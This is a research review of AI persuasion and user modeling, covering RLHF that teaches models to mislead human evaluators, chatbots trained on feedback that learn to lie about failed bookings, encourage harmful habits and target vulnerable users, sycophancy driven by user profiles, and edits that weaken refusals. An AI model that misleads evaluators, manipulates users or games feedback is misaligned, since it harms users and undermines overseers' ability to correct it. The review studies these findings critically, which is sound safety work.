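When the AI had to write at a human pace, it did about as well as a coached debater, so most of its advantage over experts seems to come from speed. Nobody tested whether debaters would do better with more time. The chat software also prevented debaters from pasting in prepared text, which a campaigner could do in real life.

If blind selection works slowly in training, developers can run more rounds and reach the same result later. A slow persuader may not get more time, because the conversation ends. If a human persuader makes 12 claims in the time an AI makes 37, the other person would have to come back twice to hear about as many from the human. Many people would not come back, so a faster writer can produce changes that a slower one would never get the chance to.

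Speed also matters when an evaluator has to check what the system says. If checking a claim takes two minutes, a reviewer with 14 minutes can check seven claims. That is more than half of the claims if the system makes 12, but less than a fifth if it makes 37. Beyond some pace, most claims go unchecked, and the reviewer's approval depends increasingly on how convincing they sound. That would weaken the feedback meant to correct the system, which is one of the signs of a change in kind.

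Some evidence suggests that such feedback is already weak. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Training on these participants' ratings would therefore have done little to discourage falsehood. However, this does not prove that speed was responsible, since people might be just as bad at noticing false claims that arrive slowly.

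The other signs of a change in kind are mostly missing. The AI persuaded people from whom it had no earlier feedback, but so did the debaters, and a large supply of facts seems to persuade most people without much adjustment. The researchers divided participants into 49 overlapping demographic, political and psychological groups. The AI had a statistically significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The advantage was widespread, although the other four groups may be exceptions and individuals within a group may differ.

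### When people judge an AI system's work

Unlike political opinions, the questions that reviewers of AI work judge often have correct answers, so researchers can count how often reviewers approve wrong ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement. The researchers used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators read a finished argument or program and could not question the model, so this experiment concerns fluent writing more than dialogue.

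For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest available tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. In all three cases, evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct.

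| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original one. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests the evaluators wrote. In the terms used earlier for the medical summaries, the models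 misled evaluators about individual outputs, but nobody tested whether the evaluators' standards had changed.

A later reanalysis casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they had no way to recognize a right answer, but training could still make the model's arguments sound more convincing.

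Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and gave both models the passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment, it had stayed close to 50%. When they kept the newer language model but withheld passages as in the original experiment, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it did not fall as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so it is unknown how often people would have approved the mistakes of the model trained with the passages.

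Wen's team replied in an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that RLHF software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates human evaluators who have no time to read it. The second argument has some force, because people do judge long documents without reading them, but it does not explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage. The original paper had also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either limitation.

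The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a tight limit on program length may have favored dense code. Even so, the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The reward also matched how evaluators behaved, since they tended to rely on simple tests. But the experiment involved ten student programmers and a model with 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about professional reviewers and current systems.

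The dispute also suggests that greater capability can reduce the incentive to mislead. A model that can find the right answer can win approval by giving it, as the corrected reading model did. Misleading arguments become useful when the system cannot do the task, or when the evaluator's checks do not distinguish good work from bad. More capable systems will do more tasks well, but developers will also give them tasks that are harder to check.

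### Newer evidence on people who check answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines conversation itself. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. Some had an AI adviser that always argued for the correct answer at first, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. The questions were hard enough that students in a pretest got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options.

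When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which adviser to trust. They followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, but the difference was not reliable. Participants relied heavily on the AI from the beginning, rather than gradually coming to trust it, and stopped only when they learned that it was wrong.

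Conversations were also much more persuasive than a fixed hint. But the hint named an answer without arguing for it, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of dialogue either. Of the tactics the researchers identified in the conversations, flattery was most strongly associated with success. Participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

These results suggest that the main protection against a persuasive but wrong system is finding out the right answer soon afterward. A programmer gets that feedback when approved code crashes the next day, but a paid rater who compares two summaries and moves on to the next pair usually does not. More capable systems may leave a larger share of evaluators without timely feedback, because the systems' mistakes are likely to be subtler and take longer to surface.

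*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements all became more common. This shows that ratings can rise along with misleading language, but not that the language made anyone a worse judge of later responses.

### Opinions about policy and ratings of AI

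Most persuasion trials measure what people think about a policy, not how they rate the AI system that argued for it. Training uses evaluators' ratings, and people may resent a chatbot that changes their mind or praise one that doesn't. A large shift in opinions on housing or immigration is therefore weak evidence, by itself, about the feedback loop.

In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the accuracy-first version changed opinions about as often as the others but received lower ratings. Participants who talked to it were also more likely to become less confident in their opinions than those who talked to the ordinary version.

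In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, limiting the AI to short, slow messages lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by 6 to 7 points. Long, rapid replies also changed more minds, so training on such ratings would favor the more persuasive style. But participants rated only the conversation they had just finished. The experiments did not test whether fast, fact-filled answers later made them less satisfied with a short, careful one.

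Testing for that would require a different design. Researchers could let some reviewers question a system about its draft, give others a fixed explanation containing the same claims, and show a third group only the draft. All three groups would then rate the same saved drafts from other systems, without any dialogue or explanation. If the first group's ratings differed from the second's, dialogue would have changed the reviewers' standards beyond any effect of the claims alone.

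Such a test would need many ratings, because individual ratings vary widely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, received scores across the entire scale. Averaging over more ratings reduces this random variation, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that it does not reduce a change that the reviewers share, even if they work independently. Without a comparison group that had not talked with the system, more data would only make the shifted standard look more certain.

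## Models of individual users

An AI system needs information about a particular person to adjust to them, but not to supply many facts. It can use that information in more or less sophisticated ways: it can react to cues in the text, represent attributes of the user, or plan what to say using a causal model of what the user believes and wants.

Suppose an auditor reviewing an AI-drafted report asks where a revenue figure comes from. A system that reacts to cues names a document because it has learned that such replies win approval. A system that represents the auditor's attributes infers from their messages that they are skeptical and prefer documents to summaries, so it can add sources to other pages before they ask. A system with a causal model infers that the figure looks wrong to the auditor because they haven't seen an invoice that arrived late. It can predict that showing them the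 invoice will settle the doubt, and that mentioning a second late invoice will raise new doubt.

All three systems might name the same invoice in reply to the auditor. Researchers can tell them apart only by looking inside the model or creating a situation in which the simpler methods fail.

### What a model represents about its user

As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers often search these for user attributes with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict something like the user's age from the numbers. But a model can be wrong about its user, and its replies depend on what it has inferred, whether or not that is true. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore use the model's own answers about the user as the target. Their method has four steps:

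1. The researchers show a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as gender, income, trust in AI and preferred kind of evidence. They vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities that the model gives to each answer.
2. One copy of the model reads only the conversation. A "read map" compresses its hidden state from about 4,000 numbers to 128.
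3. Another copy receives only a question about the user, without the conversation. A "write map" adds the 128 numbers to this copy's hidden state.
4. Training adjusts the two maps until the copy that never saw the conversation gives the same answers as the model that did. The model itself stays unchanged.

Anything the second copy gets right about a particular user must have come through the 128 numbers. Researchers can read those numbers with probes, or edit them. For example, to make the model treat a man as a woman, they subtract the average numbers for users the model took for men from the average for users it took for women, and add the result to the man's numbers.

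On Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, such edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user. Ordinary steering, which applies the same kind of edit to the full hidden state, flipped 21%, and random changes of the same size flipped 13%. The edits were not very precise, since they also flipped 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller on two other models of similar size, at 23 percentage points for OLMo-3-7B and 13 for Qwen3-8B.

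Part of this advantage comes from the method, because the write map was trained to change the answers to these same questions and ordinary steering was not. An experiment on refusals is stronger evidence, because the training never involved refusals. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% after Holmov and colleagues edited the user's inferred intent from adversarial toward benign. Editing the user's inferred gender had about as little effect as random changes.

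Holmov's team concludes that refusal depends partly on the model's estimate of who the user is. However, a harmful request is the main evidence that a user intends harm, so the edit may also have changed the model's estimate of the request.

Several of the 13 attributes would be useful for pleasing an evaluator, including trust in AI, tolerance of errors, and whether the person wants the truth or confirmation. But the models did not represent all of the attributes separately. Changing a user from skeptical to trusting shifted the representation in almost the same direction as changing one from adversarial to benign, or from hostile to conversational. A model that represents people this way might confuse a careful reviewer with a hostile one. The overlap could also come from the training data, since more than half of the texts were adversarial prompts.

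### Whether the words alone explain the probes

Earlier probing studies reported much higher accuracy. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that a classifier could reach 92–98% without any hidden states, just by counting short sequences in the text of the same conversations. All the published accuracies for reading these attributes fell within that classifier's margin of error.

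Garg recommends comparing any probe with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict on their own, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the full input. The useful measure is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers. If counting words scores 95%, a probe scores 96% and the ceiling is 100%, the probe has recovered a fifth of the gap, which could easily be noise.

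The conversations in the 2024 study were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so it could be identified from the words alone. The accuracies therefore don't show whether the model represents its user. Some other well-known probes did outperform word counts. For example, a probe for whether statements are true was 97% accurate on a kind of statement it had not seen in training, where word counts did no better than guessing.

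Holmov and colleagues found a related weakness in probes trained on conversations that contain an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar conversations but only about 0.4 on natural ones, where probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. A probe can apparently learn to detect phrases that reveal a user's attribute without learning how the model represents users who never mention it.

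Garg did not test Belief Self-Distillation, but the criticism applies to the part of it that reads users' attributes. A word counter might also predict many of the model's answers about its users, and comparing them with random numbers doesn't rule that out. The criticism is weaker against the part that edits attributes, because the refusals changed while the words of the harmful requests stayed the same. The editing results are therefore better evidence that models use a representation of the user.

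That evidence comes from small models. For larger ones, Holmov and colleagues cite *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), which found that frontier models change their behavior depending on who they infer the user to be and rarely mention doing so. An evaluator reading such a model's explanations would usually not learn that the answer depended on who was asking.

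### Planning around what a person knows and wants

A system that has a representation of a user still has to work out what to say. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test whether language models can plan with a causal model of another mind. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals. There are nine facts, one for each proposal's effect on each of three things, such as safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five and starts out preferring C. If it learned everything, it would choose B. It chooses A only if it learns two particular facts without learning the ones that favor B.

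In one game, the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. Telling it that option A speeds up development and that option C reduces safety persuades it to choose A. If the persuader adds that option B speeds up development and raises public trust, the target no longer chooses A.

The persuader's target in this experiment is a bot that always picks the proposal that best fits its values and the facts it has. It discloses both when asked but never volunteers anything, and rhetoric has no effect on it. The persuader can see the bot's knowledge and values in the "revealed" condition but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition.

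A persuader who discloses facts at random wins at most 7.5% of the time, with six disclosures. The probability of winning with n random disclosures is (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]. The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that favor B, and the bracket is the chance that n disclosures drawn from the other seven facts include both necessary ones.

In the 2025 experiment, 124 people won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones, not a significant difference. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but did no better than chance in hidden ones. Moore and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and report that all of these models did worse than people in hidden games. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%.

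In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model. They then replaced the bot with human targets in two experiments. In one, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well. In the other, they acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

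| Target | Persuader | Wins, hidden | Wins, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the bot knew and wanted, it performed at chance. With human targets, it won more often than human persuaders did in every comparison, but the difference was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. The samples were small, and the 94% represents 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers excluded about two thirds of the games in that experiment, mostly because targets' first choices did not fit their estimated values.

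Against the bot in the hidden condition, o3 asked fewer questions about the bot's knowledge and values than people did (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). With role-playing people, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won about half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of those games if the bot had made the choice after the same conversations.

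People were easier to persuade than the bot for several reasons. They often volunteered what they wanted to know. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot always kept its first choice, whereas people may have chosen the one the persuader favored. A persuader could also change how much people cared about something. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. Yet people with assigned values never made choices that served those values worse than the bot's choices would have. In 19% of games, their choices served those values better, so some of o3's wins left both sides better off.

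The hidden condition may also underestimate what o3 can do. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 could have failed because it planned poorly over several steps, because the bot was uncooperative, or because the model that classified the messages made errors. They used the April 2025 version of o3. Developers have since released much more capable models, and o3's result is weak evidence of whether those would ask better questions.

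Most evaluators behave more like the people in these experiments than like the bot, because they say what they object to. A system with a stored profile or a record of earlier conversations is also closer to the revealed condition, where o3 could already plan around a target's values far better than human persuaders could. o3 failed at finding out those values, and a profile makes that step unnecessary.

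### Training that singles out some users

A system can treat people differently without planning to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. In each round, it talked with the users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.

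They then retrained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) and began the next round. KTO makes approved replies more likely and disapproved replies less likely, and it doesn't need one of each for the same prompt. The chatbot could find better-rated replies only through random variation, so this was blind selection. The conversations took place in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
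|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a political question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

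The chatbot learned these behaviors within a few rounds when every user rewarded them. Assuming that every user would do so is least realistic for therapy, where many people would dislike being encouraged to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore had only some of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

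Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem, because the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original. A reader commenting on the researchers' summary suggested running such tests with each user's stored information included. The reply was that this would be affordable and would probably reveal some, but not all, of the harmful behavior.

When a second model filtered out training conversations it judged harmful, the booking chatbot stopped lying about tickets but more often steered users away from booking. The therapy chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline replies that passed the filter. Mildly encouraging replies got higher ratings than cautious ones, and the chatbot extrapolated from that difference to replies the filter would have removed.

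*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a summary of the paper of the same title, suggests that the number of vulnerable users in the data matters more than their share. If so, even very small groups are at risk on a large service. A company that collected ten million ratings a month would have 10,000 from a group that made up 0.1% of its raters.

### The objection that the prompt gave the answer away

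In the main experiment, the chatbot's prompt included notes on each user's character. These described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. A critic in an online forum objected that the chatbot had not learned to identify vulnerable users, because that information was already in the prompt.

Micah Carroll, one of the two lead authors, replied that this had been a poor design choice but probably hadn't made the result more likely, because describing someone as gullible should make a safety-trained model more careful with them. The chatbot also couldn't work out what to do from the label, because these users were not gullible in every respect. They rewarded replies that encouraged their habits but would not reward one that confronted them with hard truths.

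Williams and colleagues then tested four other ways of distinguishing the users:

- With no character notes but clear differences in how the users wrote, the chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than before.
- With differences that were hard to spot, it struggled to tell users apart from a single message but managed with two.
- With identical opening messages, it could distinguish users only by how they continued the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of those with the others.
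- With notes that differed only in the user's favorite color, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, it learned to target the ones who liked red. This too was faster than with the original notes.

These results answer the objection that the chatbot needed to see the word "gullible." They don't show that it could find a rare group without a clear label, because half the users in these tests were vulnerable, not 2%. All the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues point out that repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's reactions to such advice would be expensive and possibly unethical.

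Wen's partly disputed study of evaluators who approved wrong answers is cited as evidence from real people, but its models had no information about individual evaluators. In most paid rating, the model also has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

This protection disappears when raters choose their answers while talking to the model, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did, or when the rater is a user with a stored profile. The forum critic concluded from this that the same person should not be both user and rater.

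### What a user model adds to selection

The test with favorite colors shows that a system can target people while understanding very little about them. Training changes how likely a reply is after a particular text. If encouragement gets approval when the notes mention red but not when they mention blue, training makes encouragement more common in the first case and less common in the second. The system does not need to represent why liking red matters, and in this test there was no reason.

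Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and reward encouragement, and a chatbot starts by encouraging everyone 10% of the time. In each round, selection multiplies the odds of encouragement by 1.2 for the vulnerable users and divides them by 1.2 for the others. After 12 rounds, the chatbot encourages vulnerable users half of the time and the rest about 1% of the time. Its overall rate has fallen from 10% to about 2%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement.

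One proposed sign of a change in kind was that influence varies between evaluators in a way that averages hide. Blind selection can evidently produce this variation by itself, as long as something in the text distinguishes the evaluators. The variation is therefore weaker evidence of a new ability than it first appears.

Capability still affects which groups of users training can single out, because a model can learn to treat users differently only if it can detect differences between them. In the version where the difference was hard to spot, Llama-3-8B could not detect it from one message. A more capable model might have, and could probably detect subtler signs that a user likes flattery or skips footnotes.

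Representing attributes separately also reduces the amount of feedback a system needs. The 13 attributes in Belief Self-Distillation have 44 possible values, which combine into about 2.8 million kinds of user. A system that had to learn what pleases each combination would never receive enough ratings. If it could instead learn how to adjust its response for each value and add up the adjustments, it would need feedback on only 44 values. This approach fails when attributes interact, for example when brevity pleases calm experts but annoys stressed ones.

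A causal model would also let an AI succeed on first contact with someone unlike the people who supplied the feedback. Williams and colleagues' chatbot worked on new individuals, since no two conversations began the same way, but those individuals belonged to types that had appeared in its training. If a user who liked red had hated encouragement, the chatbot would presumably have encouraged them anyway.

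In MindGames, o3 won 65% of the revealed games, although the bot's values and knowledge varied from game to game and o3 saw no earlier games. No fixed argument would have worked on all those targets. But o3 had received an accurate description of each one, and its success disappeared in the hidden condition, where it had to produce that description itself. For the models tested so far in MindGames, the evidence for influence on first contact is strong only when someone else has supplied the information about the target.

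### Wrong guesses, hidden states and changing people

A system that adjusts to a person it has misread can do worse than one that treats everyone alike. Suppose the chatbot that faced identical opening messages had the same error rates in a population where 2% of users were vulnerable. Among 1,000 users, it would encourage 15 of the 20 vulnerable ones, but also 196 of the other 980. Most of the people it encouraged would dislike the encouragement, and training on their ratings would teach it to stop.

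If a wrong guess loses as much approval as a right guess gains, encouragement increases approval on average only when the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If half of users are vulnerable, any evidence that a particular user is vulnerable is enough. If only 2% are, the system needs a sign that is at least 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. The second-turn behavior in the experiment was less than four times as common in one group as in the other. Favorite colors and explicit character notes distinguished the groups much better because the researchers had matched them perfectly to the groups. Real signs of vulnerability are unlikely to be so reliable, which gives vulnerable users some protection when they are a small share of all users.

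Guesses are also likely to be poor when a user has revealed little. Holmov and colleagues found that the compressed states of different users were mostly alike, with only about 20% specific to the individual. Without other information, all three models assumed a user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, calm and well-intentioned, but they were confident only about the good intentions. Holmov's team suspects that this default reflects the conversations in its data. An evaluator who doesn't fit the default may receive answers suited to someone else until the model revises its guess based on the conversation.

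Some of what a system would need to know about a user may never appear in the text. A rater who clicks on one of two summaries doesn't say which errors they checked for, and a reviewer may reject a draft because of a rule their manager mentioned that morning. A system could ask, but the models in the MindGames papers tended to ask too little, even when asking was the only way to win. This may be partly because answers get higher ratings than questions, although neither paper tested this.

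People can also become harder to predict after a system has modeled them, as some participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* did. A stored profile would become less accurate for the same reason. Belief Self-Distillation reads what the model infers at one point in a conversation, and Holmov and colleagues leave the question of how these inferences develop over longer interactions to later work.

A system's model of an evaluator may go out of date even faster if the system itself is changing that person. Some writers expect the opposite, because a system that benefits from predicting people would gain by making them more predictable. In another forum comment, micahcarroll disputes this for systems trained on immediate reactions. A recommender that maximizes the next click has no reason to keep its users easy to predict next month, and clickbait may make them harder to predict. A chatbot trained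 on the rating of its latest answer would similarly have no reason to keep its reviewers predictable, and could make a reviewer less skeptical while its stored notes still described a skeptic.

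## Personalization at scale

A system can use personal data to tailor arguments that change someone's mind, or to agree with them in ways that please them. Suppose a system has stored that a reviewer dislikes long caveats. When the reviewer asks why a draft omits a risk, the system could defend the omission by saying the draft is easy to read. It could also leave minor risks out of every later draft. Defending the omission might change the reviewer's standards, while leaving out minor risks mainly caters to the standards they already have. So far, personal data has had a much clearer effect on how often systems agree with people than on how well they argue.

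### Tailored arguments

In their political experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models personal data in three ways:

- They added the participant's initial rating of the issue, with a written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party.
- They gave the same kinds of data to the reward model that chose among candidate replies, both in its training and in the conversations.

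Giving an AI personal data increased its persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points over the same AI without the data (uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalization added more than a point in any experiment. The average persuasive effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, so personalization increased it by about 5%. Telling a model to focus on facts increased the effect about five times as much as personalization did.

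The comparison may understate the value of knowing about a person, because the other models could also learn what participants thought from their replies. It measures only the benefit of having the information beforehand.

Earlier experiments found no clear benefit from personalization. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), tailored political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts had the same result for messages tailored to demographic traits. They cautioned in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) that they had tested only one model and one kind of prompt, and that the result might be a lower bound. The later gain of 0.43 points is consistent with that caution, but it is small given that the methods included training on personal data.

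### Why one debate experiment found so much more

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personalization works. Nine hundred people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each participant a side and an opponent, either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

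When GPT-4 had the personal data, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than in debates between people without such data. Human opponents with the data did no better than those without it.

However, the 81.2% combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data. GPT-4 without the data had 21.9% higher odds than human opponents, although that difference could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the data than without it. The article originally reported this gain as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) acknowledged a calculation error. The corrected range of uncertainty runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment cannot establish that personal data helped GPT-4.

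To compare the two experiments, an odds ratio can be converted to an approximate effect in standard deviations by the standard method of multiplying its natural logarithm by √3/π. The 49% gain becomes 0.22 standard deviations, with a range from about −0.02 to 0.45. Assuming that opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 0.43 points in the larger experiments equal about 0.02 standard deviations. This is within that range, so the results do not contradict each other. With 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, the debate experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from almost none.

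If the difference is real, the tasks could also explain it. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, while the models in the political experiments could fill a conversation with facts. Choosing an argument to suit the person may matter more when there is room for only one argument. The debaters also had to defend an assigned side. They tended to move further toward that side in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, so personalization may have prevented some of this shift. It is unclear how it would do so, because the researchers found no obvious difference in style between GPT-4's personalized and ordinary arguments.

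### Newer trials and other outcomes

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading a short post for each charity. GPT-4.5 or human writers had written the posts for a general audience, for people who shared the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or for people with the opposite profile. An older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post intended for a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman.

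The experiment with 642 people found a benefit from matching posts to readers, while the one with 658 found only a penalty for posts that used the wrong profile. A system that guesses its readers' traits would sometimes guess wrong, and the penalty for those posts could cancel much of the benefit from the matched ones.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested texts on ten divisive issues with 835 people. All the AI texts used the reader's profile, but this was not enough to make GPT-4 persuasive, as its texts changed opinions no more than neutral ones did. Training a smaller model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. The experiment cannot show what the profiles contributed because it had no generic AI text for comparison.

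Reviews do not resolve the disagreement. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) lists some studies that found a benefit from personalization and others that did not, and concludes that a strong generic message often persuades nearly as well as a tailored one. It also describes an experiment in which tests on simulated users suggested that personalized chatbots would make people behave in more environmentally friendly ways, but real participants showed no such difference. This is also a reason for caution about Williams and colleagues' simulated users. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves systematic tests of personalization to future research.

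Studies may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behavior. Instructions to provide information about an issue were among the most effective at changing attitudes but the least effective at changing behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that varying a chatbot's style in conversations about charity changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. A tailored argument might therefore raise an evaluator's approval without changing their opinion, or the reverse.

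### Tailored agreement

A user's profile has a clear effect on how much a system agrees with them, perhaps because agreeing requires only information about what they think. Persuasion also requires information about what would change their mind, which a list of demographic facts rarely contains.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written as if by an invented user and designed to get the model to agree. They measured how often the models agreed inappropriately, which included failing to challenge a claim that needed correction. They varied only the text before the message, which in some cases was a long conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words.

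| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of this user | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with this user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 |

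A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the profile's content rather than its presence. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. But personal conversations increased agreement even when they came from a different user, which suggests a personal tone has some effect by itself.

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signaled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signaled a lot.

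*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US college students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models received either no context, a student's past conversations, or a memory profile summarizing those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

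| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

At least on these questions, a system can use a profile without becoming more sycophantic, as GPT 5.1 did. In three other models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Some of the increase in sycophancy did not come from personal information, since unrelated synthetic conversations raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9.

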